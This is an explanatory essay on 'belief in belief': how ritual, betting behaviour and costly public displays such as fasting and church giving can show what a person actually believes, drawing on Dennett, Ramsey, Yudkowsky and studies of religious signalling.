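# Belief in belief: what ritual and other conduct show about what someone believes

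## What is belief in belief, and how does it differ from belief?

A person who keeps a religious fast alone at home, where nobody would know if they ate, may still privately doubt that God exists. They may think that believing in God is good, that believers keep the fast, and that a decent member of the community ought to do the same. An observer who learns of the fast will probably conclude that the person believes in the God who commands it, but that conclusion may be wrong.

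The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave belief in belief its name in *Breaking the Spell* (2006). First-order belief means taking a claim about the world to be true, such as that God exists. Belief in belief means thinking it is good, proper or useful to believe the claim, whether or not one believes it. The first is about God and the second is about people believing in God, so different evidence bears on each. An argument about the origin of the universe bears on whether God exists, while a finding that churchgoers give more to charity would bear only on whether it is good to believe. A person can therefore lose the first-order belief and keep the belief in belief. Both give a person reason to pray and fast, so observers may not notice the change.

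### Three attitudes under one name

People use "belief in belief" for at least three attitudes: thinking it good to believe, wanting others to believe, and believing that one believes. Dennett defines it as the first, though he tends to include the second. In *Preachers who are not Believers*, Dennett and LaScola (2010) write that most people think one should aspire to believe in God, work to maintain that belief and foster it in others, and feel guilty for failing to believe.

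Santa Claus illustrates the difference between the first two. In *Belief in Belief* (2007), a blog post that did much to spread the idea outside philosophy, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a child who has begun to doubt that Santa exists but still thinks it proper for children to believe in him, and so tries to push the doubts away. A few years later, the same child may help put out the milk and cookies on Christmas Eve so that a younger sibling goes on believing, an example Dennett uses in *The Pastor's Secret* (Tufts Magazine, 2010). By then the older child wants the sibling to believe but has no wish to believe personally.

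Believing that one believes something is different, because it is an opinion about one's own mind and can be mistaken. A reader's comment under *Belief in Belief* describes an acquaintance who announced, based on the Book of Revelation, that a third world war would take place by the following October. The commenter was sure that the acquaintance would sincerely say he believed this, but also that he was making no preparations for an invasion and would not be surprised when October passed without a war. If that is right, the acquaintance was wrong about what he believed, and he could have made this mistake without thinking the belief was a virtue.

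The three often occur together, which is part of why they are easy to confuse. Someone who thinks it virtuous to believe has a motive to conclude that they do believe and to recommend belief to their children.

### Four combinations

A person can believe a claim, value belief in it, do both, or do neither. The familiar case is the devout person, who does both. Dennett and his co-author Linda LaScola interviewed a Southern Baptist pastor, given the false name "Jack", who had stopped believing but had not told his wife, a "very dedicated Christian". He expected the news to turn her life upside down. She presumably believes in God and also thinks it matters a great deal that she and her husband do.

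People can also believe something without valuing the belief, which is less discussed but ordinary. In *The Dragon In My Garage*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines several people who believe that invisible dragons live in their garages and admit that holding such an odd conviction disturbs them. One of them would rather it were not true. These people seem to wish both that there were no dragon and that they did not believe in one, which are different wishes. A person who has become convinced that a parent never loved them may be in the same position.

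The trouble arises when someone values belief without having it. Another reader of Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* gave a very clear example of belief in belief in the comments, writing of being "precisely in this boat". The reader, who was Jewish, claimed to have no faith, reasoning that a person with faith would not be frightened that some archaeologist might show there had been no Exodus. The reader feared that a change of religious belief would make them a worse person, less grateful and less reverent.

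Last, a person may neither believe nor think belief worth having, but perform the ritual anyway. "Wes", a Methodist minister in Dennett and LaScola's study, comes close. He leads worship every week, but when a friend in his congregation asked whether there was a being out there somewhere, he answered "Oh, no." He regards Christianity as a means to liberal, democratic values, teaches his son that the Bible stories are only stories, and has no objection to people leaving Christianity if leaving helps them. He may not belong wholly in this fourth group, because he also has no objection to people becoming Christians if that improves their lives, and thinking a belief useful is one form of belief in belief.

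### Dennett's hypothesis about professed believers

Dennett's interest in the distinction was partly sociological. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson's June 2006 review of *Breaking the Spell* in The New York Review of Books, Dennett found evidence that many people who identify as religious believers do not believe their religion's doctrines and only regard believing them as a desirable goal.

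Dennett connected belief in belief with a theory of how religions spread. He treated religions as competing for adherents, and called a religion fit if it won converts and kept them loyal. A religion that required everyone to believe its doctrines would lose the many people who find them hard to believe. Those people can join and stay if they only have to want to believe, or to act as though they do. Belief in belief would then help a religion spread, so we would expect it to be common in the religions that survive. According to Dyson, Dennett offered the link between belief in belief and fitness as a hypothesis to test, and regretted how little relevant research there was.

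Some of Dennett's evidence came from conversation. He recounts in Tufts Magazine that while he was working on the book, lay leaders and regular churchgoers routinely told him off the record that they did not believe their own church's creed. They said that the creed didn't matter, but that the community and the good it could do did. These people are professed believers who do not believe, but it is much less clear that they believe in belief. Someone who says that the creed does not matter values belonging, and it would be odd to describe them as thinking it important to believe the creed. The confessions therefore support only the first part of Dennett's hypothesis, that many professed believers lack the belief, and not the second, that what they have instead is a high opinion of believing.

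LaScola, a clinical social worker and qualitative researcher, interviewed five Protestant ministers who were still serving, three from liberal denominations and two from conservative ones. All five secretly did not believe what many of their parishioners thought they believed and ought to believe. "Adam", from the conservative Church of Christ, said he was play acting the role of a believer on Sunday mornings. Dennett and LaScola write that some of the five still believed in belief and others no longer did. Their reasons for staying were often practical, such as a salary, a spouse, or having no friends outside the church. So conduct that looked the same to parishioners for years came from people who differed both in what they believed and in whether they still believed in belief.

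Dennett acknowledges that five volunteers cannot establish how common any of this is. Two other men declined to take part because they objected to the term "non-believing". Both firmly called themselves believers, though neither believed in a supernatural God. Dennett and LaScola blame a long habit of tolerating different meanings of "God", which has left many people able to say sincerely that they do not know what "Do you believe in God?" means. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) remarked that attributing beliefs can look like a dark and risky business when the beliefs are religious. His general answer was the intentional stance, the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

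### The dragon in the garage

A person who believes and a person who only values believing can act so similarly that it would help to have some sign that distinguishes them. Yudkowsky found a possible one in Sagan's story about a dragon.

In Sagan's story, a man says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. His visitor looks in and sees a ladder, some empty paint cans and an old tricycle. The man explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor offers to spread flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says it floats. He adds that an infrared sensor would not detect the fire, because it gives off no heat, and that spray paint would not stick to the dragon, because it has no body. Sagan's point is that if no conceivable observation could count against the dragon's existence, it is hard to say how the dragon differs from no dragon at all.

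Suppose the visitor proposes to measure the carbon dioxide in the air, and the man says, before anyone takes a measurement, that this dragon does not breathe. To do that reliably, he has to know how the measurement will come out. Yudkowsky argues that the man must therefore have an accurate model of the garage, one without a dragon, somewhere in his mind.

A person who really expected a dragon would see the measurement as a chance to prove the doubters wrong, since dragons might well breathe, and would have to become a little less sure if the reading came back normal. Yudkowsky allows that someone may both believe in the dragon and think it good to believe in it. Such a person will still risk a prediction, and may even agree to stop believing in the dragon if the prediction fails. Excuses made in advance indicate that a person thinks it good to believe in the dragon but doesn't actually expect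 one.

This is a good test, though narrower than it looks. A commenter under *Belief in Belief* objected that people can invent such excuses on the spot without an accurate model, as students do when they defend a hopeless position late at night. The objection has some force, because a man who has resolved to deny every test needs only that one rule, and he can follow it without considering what is in the garage. But the most likely reason he chose that rule, rather than accepting every test, is that he expected the tests to go badly.

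A sincere believer who has already tried the flour and the sensor is a harder case. He has learned from experience that his dragon leaves no traces, so he predicts another failure for the same reason the visitor does. Many religious doctrines have always described a God who does not submit to experiments. A believer in such a God who expects nothing from a laboratory test of prayer is following the doctrine, not making an excuse for it. The test of belief therefore discriminates well when the claim, plainly stated, predicts something observable and the claimant retreats from that prediction as soon as someone proposes to check it. It does not apply to someone who fasts alone and makes no claim about what anyone would observe.

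Yudkowsky also doubts that many people can calmly think "I do not believe this, but it would be good if I did", as Dennett's description seems to suggest. If believing is the virtue, then people who admit to themselves that they only value the belief are admitting that they lack the virtue. So a person who only believes in belief will usually think that they believe. They can do this without any inner speech, just by flinching from the thought of giving the belief up, while their ordinary expectations about the garage stay the same.

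The amendment is plausible, but it has exceptions, and Yudkowsky makes one for people unusually able to acknowledge their own lack of virtue. Dennett's churchgoers readily admitted their unbelief, but Yudkowsky's reasoning would predict this, because they had stopped regarding the creed as important. The reader who feared becoming a worse person is a better counterexample, having admitted both the lack of faith and the wish to keep it. In a later comment, however, evidently the same person reports being "kind of ... done" with religion and finding that the sense of justice they had been afraid of losing was still there. One case proves little, but it suggests that an admitted belief in belief may be unstable, and that the stable kind involves some self-deception.

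If Yudkowsky is mostly right, asking people what they believe does not help to identify those who have only belief in belief, even under a promise of confidentiality, because they will sincerely give the believer's answer.

### Atheists who seem to prefer belief

Psychologists have started with people who say openly that they do not believe and looked for signs that they approve of belief. Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such study, *Belief in belief*, in eight comparatively secular countries: Canada, China, Czechia, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Viet Nam. They recruited 5,400 people and kept the 3,804 who passed two attention checks, between 436 and 502 per country.

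They relied on a quirk of judgement that philosophers call the Knobe effect, or side-effect effect, rather than asking people directly whether belief is good. In the original experiment, a company's chief executive adopts a policy for profit, knowing it will also affect the environment. People who read that the policy harmed the environment tend to say that the executive harmed it intentionally. People who read that it helped are much less inclined to say that he helped intentionally. If bad side effects look more intentional than good ones, a researcher can use judgements of intention to infer what people regard as bad.

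In the new version, a journalist tells her editor that a story about religion will sell newspapers and will also make some people believe that God doesn't exist. The editor replies that he doesn't care about the effect on people's beliefs and only wants the money. The newspaper prints the story, and some readers who had believed in God change their minds. Participants then answer yes or no to whether the editor intended to make people believe that God doesn't exist. Other participants read an otherwise identical story in which unbelievers come to believe that God exists.

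Participants were more likely to answer yes when the story produced atheists, with an odds ratio of 1.42 (89% credible interval 1.09 to 1.83). If 40% of people said yes in the version that produced believers, that ratio would mean about 49% in the version that produced atheists. The effect was largest in the United Kingdom (1.80) and practically absent in Viet Nam (1.02). Among participants who had ticked "I don't believe in God (or gods)", the odds ratio was about 1.6, though with a wide interval (about 1.1 to 2.5). There is no sign in the data that the effect was weaker among atheists than among other participants.

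So far this is a result about how people judge editors. Treating it as a result about belief in belief takes two further steps. The first is to rule out other explanations, which Gervais and colleagues discuss candidly. Participants may have imagined different stories in the two cases, perhaps a horrific one that would drive people to atheism and a heartwarming one that would bring them to faith. Or they may have reasoned that people reveal more about their intentions when they go against a social norm than when they follow it, and taken the spread of atheism to be against the norm. The researchers reply to the second suggestion that norms in favour of religion are presumably weak in such secular countries. This does little to answer it, because their own explanation of the effect is that centuries of religion leave traces in people's intuitions after belief has gone, and a lingering sense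 that religion is the norm would be one of those traces.

The other step concerns which attitude the task could measure even if it works as intended. The editor's story changes what *other people* believe. An atheist who finds that change regrettable may want others to go on believing, as the older child does with Santa, without thinking that he ought to believe himself. He may also reject the preference on reflection, since the task measures a quick intuition rather than a considered view. Because each participant read only one version, the study shows a difference between groups and cannot identify any individual who values belief. The result does make it harder to assume that approval of religion disappears when belief does, but it doesn't show how many people in a congregation are there because they approve of believing.

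### How much a fast is worth as evidence

Two ideas from probability help to say what the solitary fast contributes. A degree of belief is how likely a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another, and it measures how strongly the observation favours the first. (Gervais and colleagues report a close relative of it: their data were about 54 times as probable under a model in which the direction of the story mattered as under one in which it did not.)

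Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of believers in some community would keep the fast when alone, compared with 5% of people who neither believe nor value belief. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. If an observer thinks someone is equally likely to belong to either group, learning that the person kept the fast alone should raise the observer's probability that they believe from 0.5 to about 0.95. Now suppose that 60% of people who value belief without having it would also keep the fast alone. The ratio between believers and this group is only 1.5, so an observer choosing between these two groups should move from 0.5 to 0.6.

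The fast is strong evidence that the person is not indifferent to religion but weak evidence that they believe in God. It is weak only because of the assumption that 60% of people who merely value belief would also fast. If such people would eat when nobody was looking, the figure might be 10%. The likelihood ratio would then rise to 9, and the observer should end with a probability of 0.9 that the person believes in God.

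## How can conduct show what someone believes?

The percentages given for the solitary fast were only assumed. To estimate them better, an observer needs an account of how beliefs combine with other motives to produce conduct. Dennett's intentional stance is one such account, and it is close to how people already guess at each other's thoughts.

### The intentional stance, step by step

The method Dennett describes in *True Believers* starts with an observer deciding to treat something as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. When predictions go wrong, the observer revises the assumptions, often by supposing that the agent is less than perfectly rational.

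Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to someone. People generally believe the truths they have come across that matter to them. A man who stood by while someone loaded a gun will struggle to persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs need an explanation, which usually involves true ones. For example, someone might believe a false rumour because a friend passed it on, and they are right that the friend is clever and wasn't trying to deceive them. A desire for something harmful also needs an explanation, while a desire for food or comfort doesn't.

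Suppose a neighbour applies all this to a woman who fasts alone at home. The neighbour can safely assume that she knows the date and the rules of the fast, and that she knows nobody can see into her kitchen. The neighbour has less reason to assume that she believes in God, because she has encountered claims that God exists rather than God. Her parents told her that God exists and she trusts them, so she may believe it, but the same upbringing would also have taught her that good people believe in God. She must also want something that makes hunger worthwhile, most obviously to obey God or to be the kind of person who believes in God. Either desire makes the fast rational, so the neighbour has two interpretations to choose between.

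Dennett is wary of interpretations that attribute beliefs too easily. He imagines someone who attributes to the lectern in a lecture hall the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and the desire to remain there. This person correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone already knew that. An interpretation is worth having when it lets an observer predict something that wasn't already obvious.

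By that standard, the neighbour gains little by using belief in God only to explain a fast she already knows about. She would do better to ask what else the woman would do or feel if she believed. A woman who absent-mindedly eats a biscuit during the fast might be frightened if she thinks God watches her, but more ashamed than afraid if she only values belief.

We can also ask people what they believe, but Dennett thinks their words are a less exact guide than they seem. He imagines a diner who orders baked beans and has to tell the waiter how many. To put a desire into words, people often have to commit themselves to something more precise than they had in mind, and Dennett thinks the same happens with beliefs. He distinguishes beliefs from what he calls opinions, which are roughly bets on the truth of a particular sentence. A creed is a list of such sentences, so someone who affirms it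 every week, even sincerely, may have an opinion in Dennett's sense that has little to do with what they expect to happen in daily life.

### Patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that belief is as real as other patterns are, though this method can make it sound like something that exists only in the observer's mind. He illustrates this with pictures made of dots. Each has 900 dots, printed in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white that form five black bars, with some amount of random noise. Any of the pictures can be described by listing every dot, but for a picture with little noise, it is much shorter to give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of this kind is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions takes so much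 space that the rule saves nothing.

Beliefs and desires give a short description of behaviour. Dennett imagines a contest between a human being and a Martian who knows all of physics but has never thought of people as having beliefs. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, including those in every car that Mr Gardner might have hit on the way. The Martian has missed something real, which is that Mr Gardner could have driven another route or bought another bottle and the evening would have gone much the same.

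A description of someone's beliefs that allows for noise may have an equally good rival. In Dennett's example, two observers, Brown and Jones, agree about most of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella but sometimes make different predictions. Each is right in some of these cases and dismisses his wrong predictions as noise. Dennett thinks that if neither can find a pattern in his errors that would improve his interpretation, there may be no deeper fact about which of them is describing Ella's real beliefs.

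The neighbour doesn't have to be in that position. Her two interpretations of the woman should imply different things about what the woman would do in some situations other than the fast, and the neighbour has to find those situations.

### What behaviour proves on three views of belief

For Dennett, a person believes something if the belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts their behaviour. Their behaviour as a whole, including what they would do in situations that never arise, therefore determines what they believe, so far as anything does, while a single act such as a fast determines very little.

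The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are mental representations, written in a language of thought that the brain uses as a computer uses symbols. On this view, someone who believes in God has stored a sentence meaning that God exists, while someone who believes in belief has stored a different sentence, meaning that it is good to believe that God exists. Behaviour is an effect of what a person has stored, so it can be very good evidence of a belief, as a fever is of an infection, but it is never the belief itself. Two women could in principle fast, pray and talk identically all their lives while only one of them believed.

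Dennett takes the case for a language of thought seriously because a finite brain copes with an apparently unlimited range of new thoughts and situations, and a language is the only known system that can represent so much with so little. He thinks this justifies pursuing the hypothesis, but not being sure of it. His main complaint, in *Real Patterns*, is that Fodor treats the pattern in behaviour as real only if there is a matching pattern in the brain. The design of a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in the bird represents them. Likewise, people's behaviour might show orderly reasoning that isn't explicitly represented in their brains.

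In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore criticise a view they find in Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, only a way of talking that people cannot do without. On that view, it would be odd to ask whether the woman really believes in God. But Dennett insists in *Real Patterns* that beliefs are real enough to deserve the name, so the objection works better against his earlier formulation than his later one.

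The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a third view, that to believe something is to have most of a typical bundle of dispositions to act, feel and think. Someone who believes in God will tend to pray when frightened, feel surprise at an argument that God does not exist, silently agree when another person mentions God's goodness, and draw conclusions from God's existence when making plans. On this view the solitary fast is more than a symptom of belief, because being disposed to fast is a small part of believing. But a person who only values belief has that disposition too. Even a complete record of someone's outward behaviour would leave out part of the bundle, because some of the dispositions concern what the person feels.

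When we can't look inside someone's head, the three views support much the same method, which is to look at the person's conduct across many situations. The views differ when two interpretations of a woman's beliefs both fit everything she would ever do. Fodor would expect her brain to contain the answer, Schwitzgebel would ask what she feels, and Dennett would allow that there may be no further fact about which interpretation is right.

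### Why one act never fixes a belief

People act on beliefs and desires together, so an observer can always explain an act by supposing a stronger belief and a weaker desire, or the reverse. In *Truth and Probability* (1931), the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief numerically by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected defining a belief's strength by the strength of the feeling that comes with it, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted.

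Ramsey imagines a traveller at a crossroads who has taken the road he thinks is probably right. He sees someone across the fields who could tell him the way. Whether he goes over to ask depends on how much trouble that is, how much it matters to arrive at the right place, and how sure he is of the road. Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 10 more to him than arriving at the wrong one, and his degree of belief that he is on the right road is p. Asking then saves him an expected loss of 10(1 − p). If the most trouble he would take to ask is 2 on the same scale, then 10(1 − p) = 2, so his degree of belief is 0.8.

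The calculation depends on knowing that arriving at the right place is worth 10 more to the traveller. If it were worth only 4 more, the same limit of 2 would mean that p was 0.5. Someone who sees him walk past once doesn't even learn his limit, only that asking was more trouble to him that day than it was worth.

Ramsey's solution was to look at many choices. The first step is to find a claim that the person does not care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called ethically neutral, and that they think is as likely to be true as false. A coin landing heads will usually do, as the person shows by not minding whether the better prize comes with heads or tails. Gambles on the coin can then place everything else they want on a scale of value. If someone is indifferent between a bicycle and a coin toss for a car or nothing, the bicycle is worth half as much to them as the car. The last step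 is to offer gambles on the claim of interest. Suppose someone is indifferent between a prize worth 8 and a gamble that gives a prize worth 10 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Their degree of belief in the claim is then 0.8.

Some people object to ethically neutral claims, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a version of the theory without them. The claim that God exists is far from neutral, but this is a small worry here because Ramsey needs only one neutral claim to build the scale, and a coin toss can supply it. A bigger problem arises at the last step, because the truth of the doctrine may change what the prize is worth.

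### Bets and the surgeon's wife

How much a person values something can depend on how the world turns out, which economists call the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of an outsider who watches how a local expert bets to learn who will win an election in a remote country. The expert is convinced that a certain candidate will win, but she detests him so much that money would mean nothing to her if he did, so she has no reason to bet on him. Seeing that she doesn't bet on him, the outsider concludes that he will lose.

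Baccelli also works through a case well known to decision theorists. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from how he bets. In one version, Mr Smith would be downhearted if she died and would enjoy any sum of money half as much. He thinks her chances are even, so a bet that pays x if she lives and y if she dies is worth ½x + ¼y to him. That ranks all bets in the same order as ⅔x + ⅓y, which is how he would value them if money were worth the same to him either way and he gave her a two-thirds chance of survival. However many bets the decision theorist offers him, she cannot tell from his choices whether he thinks his wife's chance of survival is one-half or two-thirds.

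If his wife's death would leave Mr Smith so devastated that money meant nothing to him, a decision theorist who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thinks she cannot die. If her death would instead make him more cautious with money, or make him prefer having less of it, his bets would fail the consistency conditions that the method relies on. But the bets of the downhearted and the devastated husbands pass all of those conditions, so the conditions do not reveal the problem. Baccelli thinks that methods in Ramsey's style either have the same problem or cannot express it, and that a complete solution requires knowing not only the person's choices but also their preferences between things they could never actually choose between.

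By 1929 Ramsey had moved away from treating a degree of belief as a psychological quantity. In a postscript to his essay, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treats degrees of belief as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This is closer to Dennett, for whom beliefs belong to the best account of what a person does. Mr Smith's case is a problem for anyone who takes "what a person does" to mean only betting, since he has an opinion about the operation that his bets cannot reveal. But his wife could look for evidence of it in what he tells strangers who face the same operation, where his own grief is not at stake.

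Something similar is harder to find for religion. God either exists for everyone or for no one, so nobody can consider the question in somebody else's case, as a surgeon can consider the same operation on somebody else's wife. Few claims are also more likely to change what money is worth than the claim that there is a God who promises the faithful eternal life.

### Three people who keep the same fast

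Some simple arithmetic shows how the trade-off works for ritual. Suppose a person performs a ritual when

pB + s + v > c

Here p is the person's degree of belief in the doctrine, B is the reward they expect from the ritual if the doctrine is true, such as God's favour, and s is the value of being seen to perform it. The value they place on being a believer is v, which they get whether or not the doctrine is true, and the burden of the ritual is c. This rule is invented for illustration and isn't a finding about how people decide. A person can follow it without doing sums before a fast, just as Mr Gardner could choose where to buy the wine without calculating.

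Let the cost of a day's fast be 10. The three people in the table fast alone, so s is 0.

| | p | B | v | pB + v | If B falls by a third | Even-money bet on the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 8, stops | accepts |
| Ben | 0.05 | 15 | 10 | 10.75 | 10.5, continues | declines |
| Cy | 0.01 | 1,100 | 0 | 11 | about 7.3, stops | declines |

Ana thinks the doctrine is probably true and fasts for the reward. Ben has belief in belief. He thinks the doctrine is almost certainly false, but being a believer matters to him, and he would feel he had let himself down by eating. Cy is even more doubtful than Ben and does not care about being a believer, but he thinks even a small chance of such a large reward is worth a day's hunger, much as in Pascal's wager. An observer who knows only that all three fast cannot tell them apart.

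Making the fast harder would not help much. Ana would put up with a cost of almost 12, Cy almost 11 and Ben almost 10.75. If the cost rose to 10.9, Ben would give up and Cy would carry on, although Ben's degree of belief is five times Cy's. How much someone will endure for a doctrine depends on the whole sum on the left of the rule, and p is only one part of it.

Changing one ingredient at a time is more informative. Suppose a religious authority that all three respect announces that the fast earns a third less merit than everyone thought. Ana and Cy stop fasting, because the reward was their only reason. Ben's total hardly changes, so he continues. Then suppose someone offers each of them an even-money bet that the doctrine is true, leaving aside who would settle it. A person who cares only about the money should accept if p is above 0.5. Only Ana accepts, which distinguishes her from Cy,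 and the first test already distinguished Ben from both of them.

These neat results depend on the numbers. If Ana had expected a reward of 20, her total after the announcement would have been about 10.7, and she would have continued as Ben did. How far the reward can fall before each person stops is more revealing. Given her degree of belief, Ana stops once the reward falls to 12.5, whatever it was at first, while Ben continues until it is gone.

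The bet has Mr Smith's problem. Suppose Ana thinks money would be worth only a fifth as much to her if the doctrine were true, because she would have better things to look forward to. Winning a pound then has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and losing one has an expected loss of 0.2, so she declines even though her degree of belief is still 0.8. She might also decline because she thinks it is wrong to gamble on God. Accepting the bet would be stronger evidence of belief than declining it would be of a lack of belief.

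### What the rule leaves out

People also fast out of habit, and the rule has no term for habit. The rule also doesn't allow the cost to change with belief, though hunger may be easier to bear for someone who is sure that it pleases God. An announcement that the fast earns less merit could also make some people trust the doctrine less, or make keeping the fast seem less important to being a believer, in which case p or v would change along with B.

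The most serious omission is that v may depend on p. Many people think it good to believe in God because they think God exists, and they would see nothing admirable in the belief if they became convinced that there was no God. A woman might have the same degree of belief as Ana, 0.8, but expect a reward of only 3 and value being a believer at 12 times her degree of belief. Her total is 2.4 + 9.6, or 12, the same as Ana's. When the reward falls by a third, her total drops to 11.2, and she goes on fasting, like Ben. This shows only that she isn't fasting for the reward, and an observer who concluded that she merely values belief would be wrong, because she is a firm believer.

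The observer could tell her from Ben if both lost nearly all their belief. With p at 0.01 and the original rewards, her total would fall to 0.15 and she would stop fasting, while Ben's would be 10.15 and he would continue. Nobody can arrange this as an experiment, but people do lose their faith, and whether they still keep the fasts afterwards is evidence of what the fasts had meant to them.

For other people v may rise as p falls. The reader of Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* who feared becoming a worse person without religion may have been like this, at least for a time. Someone secure in their faith may think little about being a believer, but care a great deal about it once they begin to doubt. Suppose such a person expects a reward of 15 and values being a believer at 10(1 − p). The left side of the rule is then 15p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 5p, which is more than 10 for any p above zero. This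 person will keep the fast whether they are nearly certain that the doctrine is true or nearly certain that it is false, so an observer can't tell which from seeing them keep it.

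## What does a costly public ritual show?

Ana, Ben and Cy fasted alone, so the value of being seen, s, was zero for all of them. But most religious ritual takes place in front of other people, who may like and trust a person more for taking part. This gives even people who care nothing for the doctrine a reason to join in. Two main theories describe how observers may still learn something from a public ritual. The theory of costly signalling is about how they learn whom to trust, and the theory of credibility-enhancing displays is about how they learn what to believe.

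### Why a signal has to cost something

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some animals advertise their quality by handicapping themselves. A peacock carries a large train, and a gazelle chased by a predator may waste time leaping into the air. Zahavi argued that only a strong, healthy animal can bear such a handicap, so anyone watching can take it as a sign of strength.

A signal of some quality has to do more harm to animals that lack the quality. If growing a long train did every peacock 5 units of harm and winning a mate brought 10 units of benefit, they would all grow one and the peahens would learn nothing about which were strong. The train is informative if it does 5 units of harm to a strong peacock and 15 to a weak one. An honest signal could even be harmless, as long as faking it did enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

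The anthropologist William Irons, who had lived for thirty months among the Yomut Turkmen, applied similar reasoning to religion in the 1990s. He thought their Islamic rituals communicated commitment to the community and its moral rules. Any group whose members help each other has to worry about free-riders, who take help and give none. If the group's rituals are too burdensome for free-riders, members can trust the people who keep performing them.

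The analogy with peacocks is imperfect because a weak peacock cannot grow a splendid train, whereas someone who has lost their faith can still give money, avoid pork and recite prayers. Hunger is also just as unpleasant for a believer as for an unbeliever. In their review *Religious signaling and prosociality*, Northover, Quillien and colleagues (2024) raise this problem and collect the proposed solutions. Some burdens differ between people: a high earner gives up more by joining a group that bans worldly pursuits, and a fraud risks being found out and expelled. More often, people differ in what they expect to gain. A believer may expect an afterlife of bliss, while a Catholic priest who had lost his faith and was leaving the priesthood called going to Mass "just a waste of time".

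Lang and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment that Northover and colleagues describe. Czech university students played a game that identified who contributed to a common pot and who kept their money. They then chose which of two groups to join for more rounds. In one version, one group required members to give up 15% of their money before each round, which benefited nobody. Of the cooperative students, 57% chose that group, compared with 32% of the free-riders. If the two kinds of student were equally common, the group that required payment would be about 64% cooperators and 36% free-riders.

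Under the rule from the previous section, people perform a ritual when pB + s + v > c. Suppose Dee neither believes in God nor values belief, and the ritual costs 10. She stays at home if her neighbours' good opinion is worth 9 to her, and joins in if it is worth 12. If the community then made the ritual harder, raising the cost to 15, Dee would drop out. Ana, Ben and Cy would not, because adding 12 for the neighbours' good opinion to their earlier totals gives them 24, 22.75 and 23. A costly public ritual can therefore separate Dee from the others, but it doesn't separate Ben, who only values belief, from Ana, who believes. Dee may also come back if the neighbours admire the harder ritual more.

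### Why learners copy people who pay

We learn most of what we know from other people, some of whom could gain by persuading us of things they don't believe themselves. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes that people evolved to guard against this by giving more weight to someone's words when that person also does things that would seem costly to anyone who believed otherwise. He calls these acts credibility-enhancing displays.

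*The Importance of Religious Displays for Belief Acquisition and Secularization* (Lanman, 2012) gathers some evidence for this. Children refuse food from a stranger until the stranger eats some. They believe in germs more readily than in the Tooth Fairy, although they can see neither, and a likely reason is that adults wash their hands because of germs. In one study, criminals were more persuasive when they argued for giving the courts more power rather than less.

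In Henrich's mathematical model, a belief makes a costly practice seem worthwhile, and the practice makes the belief convincing. Each can then sustain the other, even if the practice doesn't benefit the people who perform it. He thinks this may help explain why people worship God but not Mickey Mouse, though millions know about both. Children see adults fast and make other sacrifices for God but not for Mickey Mouse.

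### The collection plate

Suppose a woman puts £50 in the collection plate every Sunday, where the people in her pew can see. On the signalling account, they conclude that she is committed to the church and become more willing to lend her money or look after her children. Someone who planned to leave in a month would not think their good opinion was worth £50 a week. The signal could work just as well if nobody in the church believed in God.

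Her son is also watching. On Henrich's account, he sees that giving away so much money would be senseless unless she really thought God wanted it, so he becomes more inclined to believe in God himself. He is judging whether her belief is sincere rather than whether she is loyal to the congregation.

Now suppose Ben is the one giving £50. The people in his pew are probably right to rely on him, because being a believer matters to him and he is likely to stay. But a child who concludes that Ben is convinced of God's existence is mistaken. If the adults have misjudged Ben, they will find out when he fails to help them, whereas the child may never learn of the mistake and could grow up to be a sincere believer because of Ben's example.

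### What villagers conclude from each other's rituals

The anthropologist Eleanor Power spent 20 months studying what observers conclude from ritual in two villages of Hindus and Christians in Tamil Nadu, South India. Some villagers walk across hot coals, pierce themselves with spears or become possessed by a deity, while others just go to a temple or church every week. For *Discerning devotion* (2016), her team asked 782 adults, 97% of those in the villages, to name people who were generous, devout, hardworking and so on. Power then compared their answers with what each person did.

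Villagers who worshipped weekly were more likely to be on the list of generous people, with an odds ratio of 1.83. Power scored public rituals by how often people performed them and how costly they were, and the odds ratio for that score was 1.04. The two ratios are hard to compare because the first contrasts weekly worshippers with everyone else, while the second presumably gives the effect of one more point on the scale. Possession had no significant effect.

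Power's later paper, *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India*, allows a fairer comparison. She estimated a 4.1% chance that a 30-year-old woman and another woman of the same caste, with one friend in common, would each turn to the other for support. The chance rose to 4.6% if the first woman worshipped regularly, and to 4.4% if she had instead performed one costly and difficult public ritual in the past year. Both effects are small, but these people have many other ways of judging each other.

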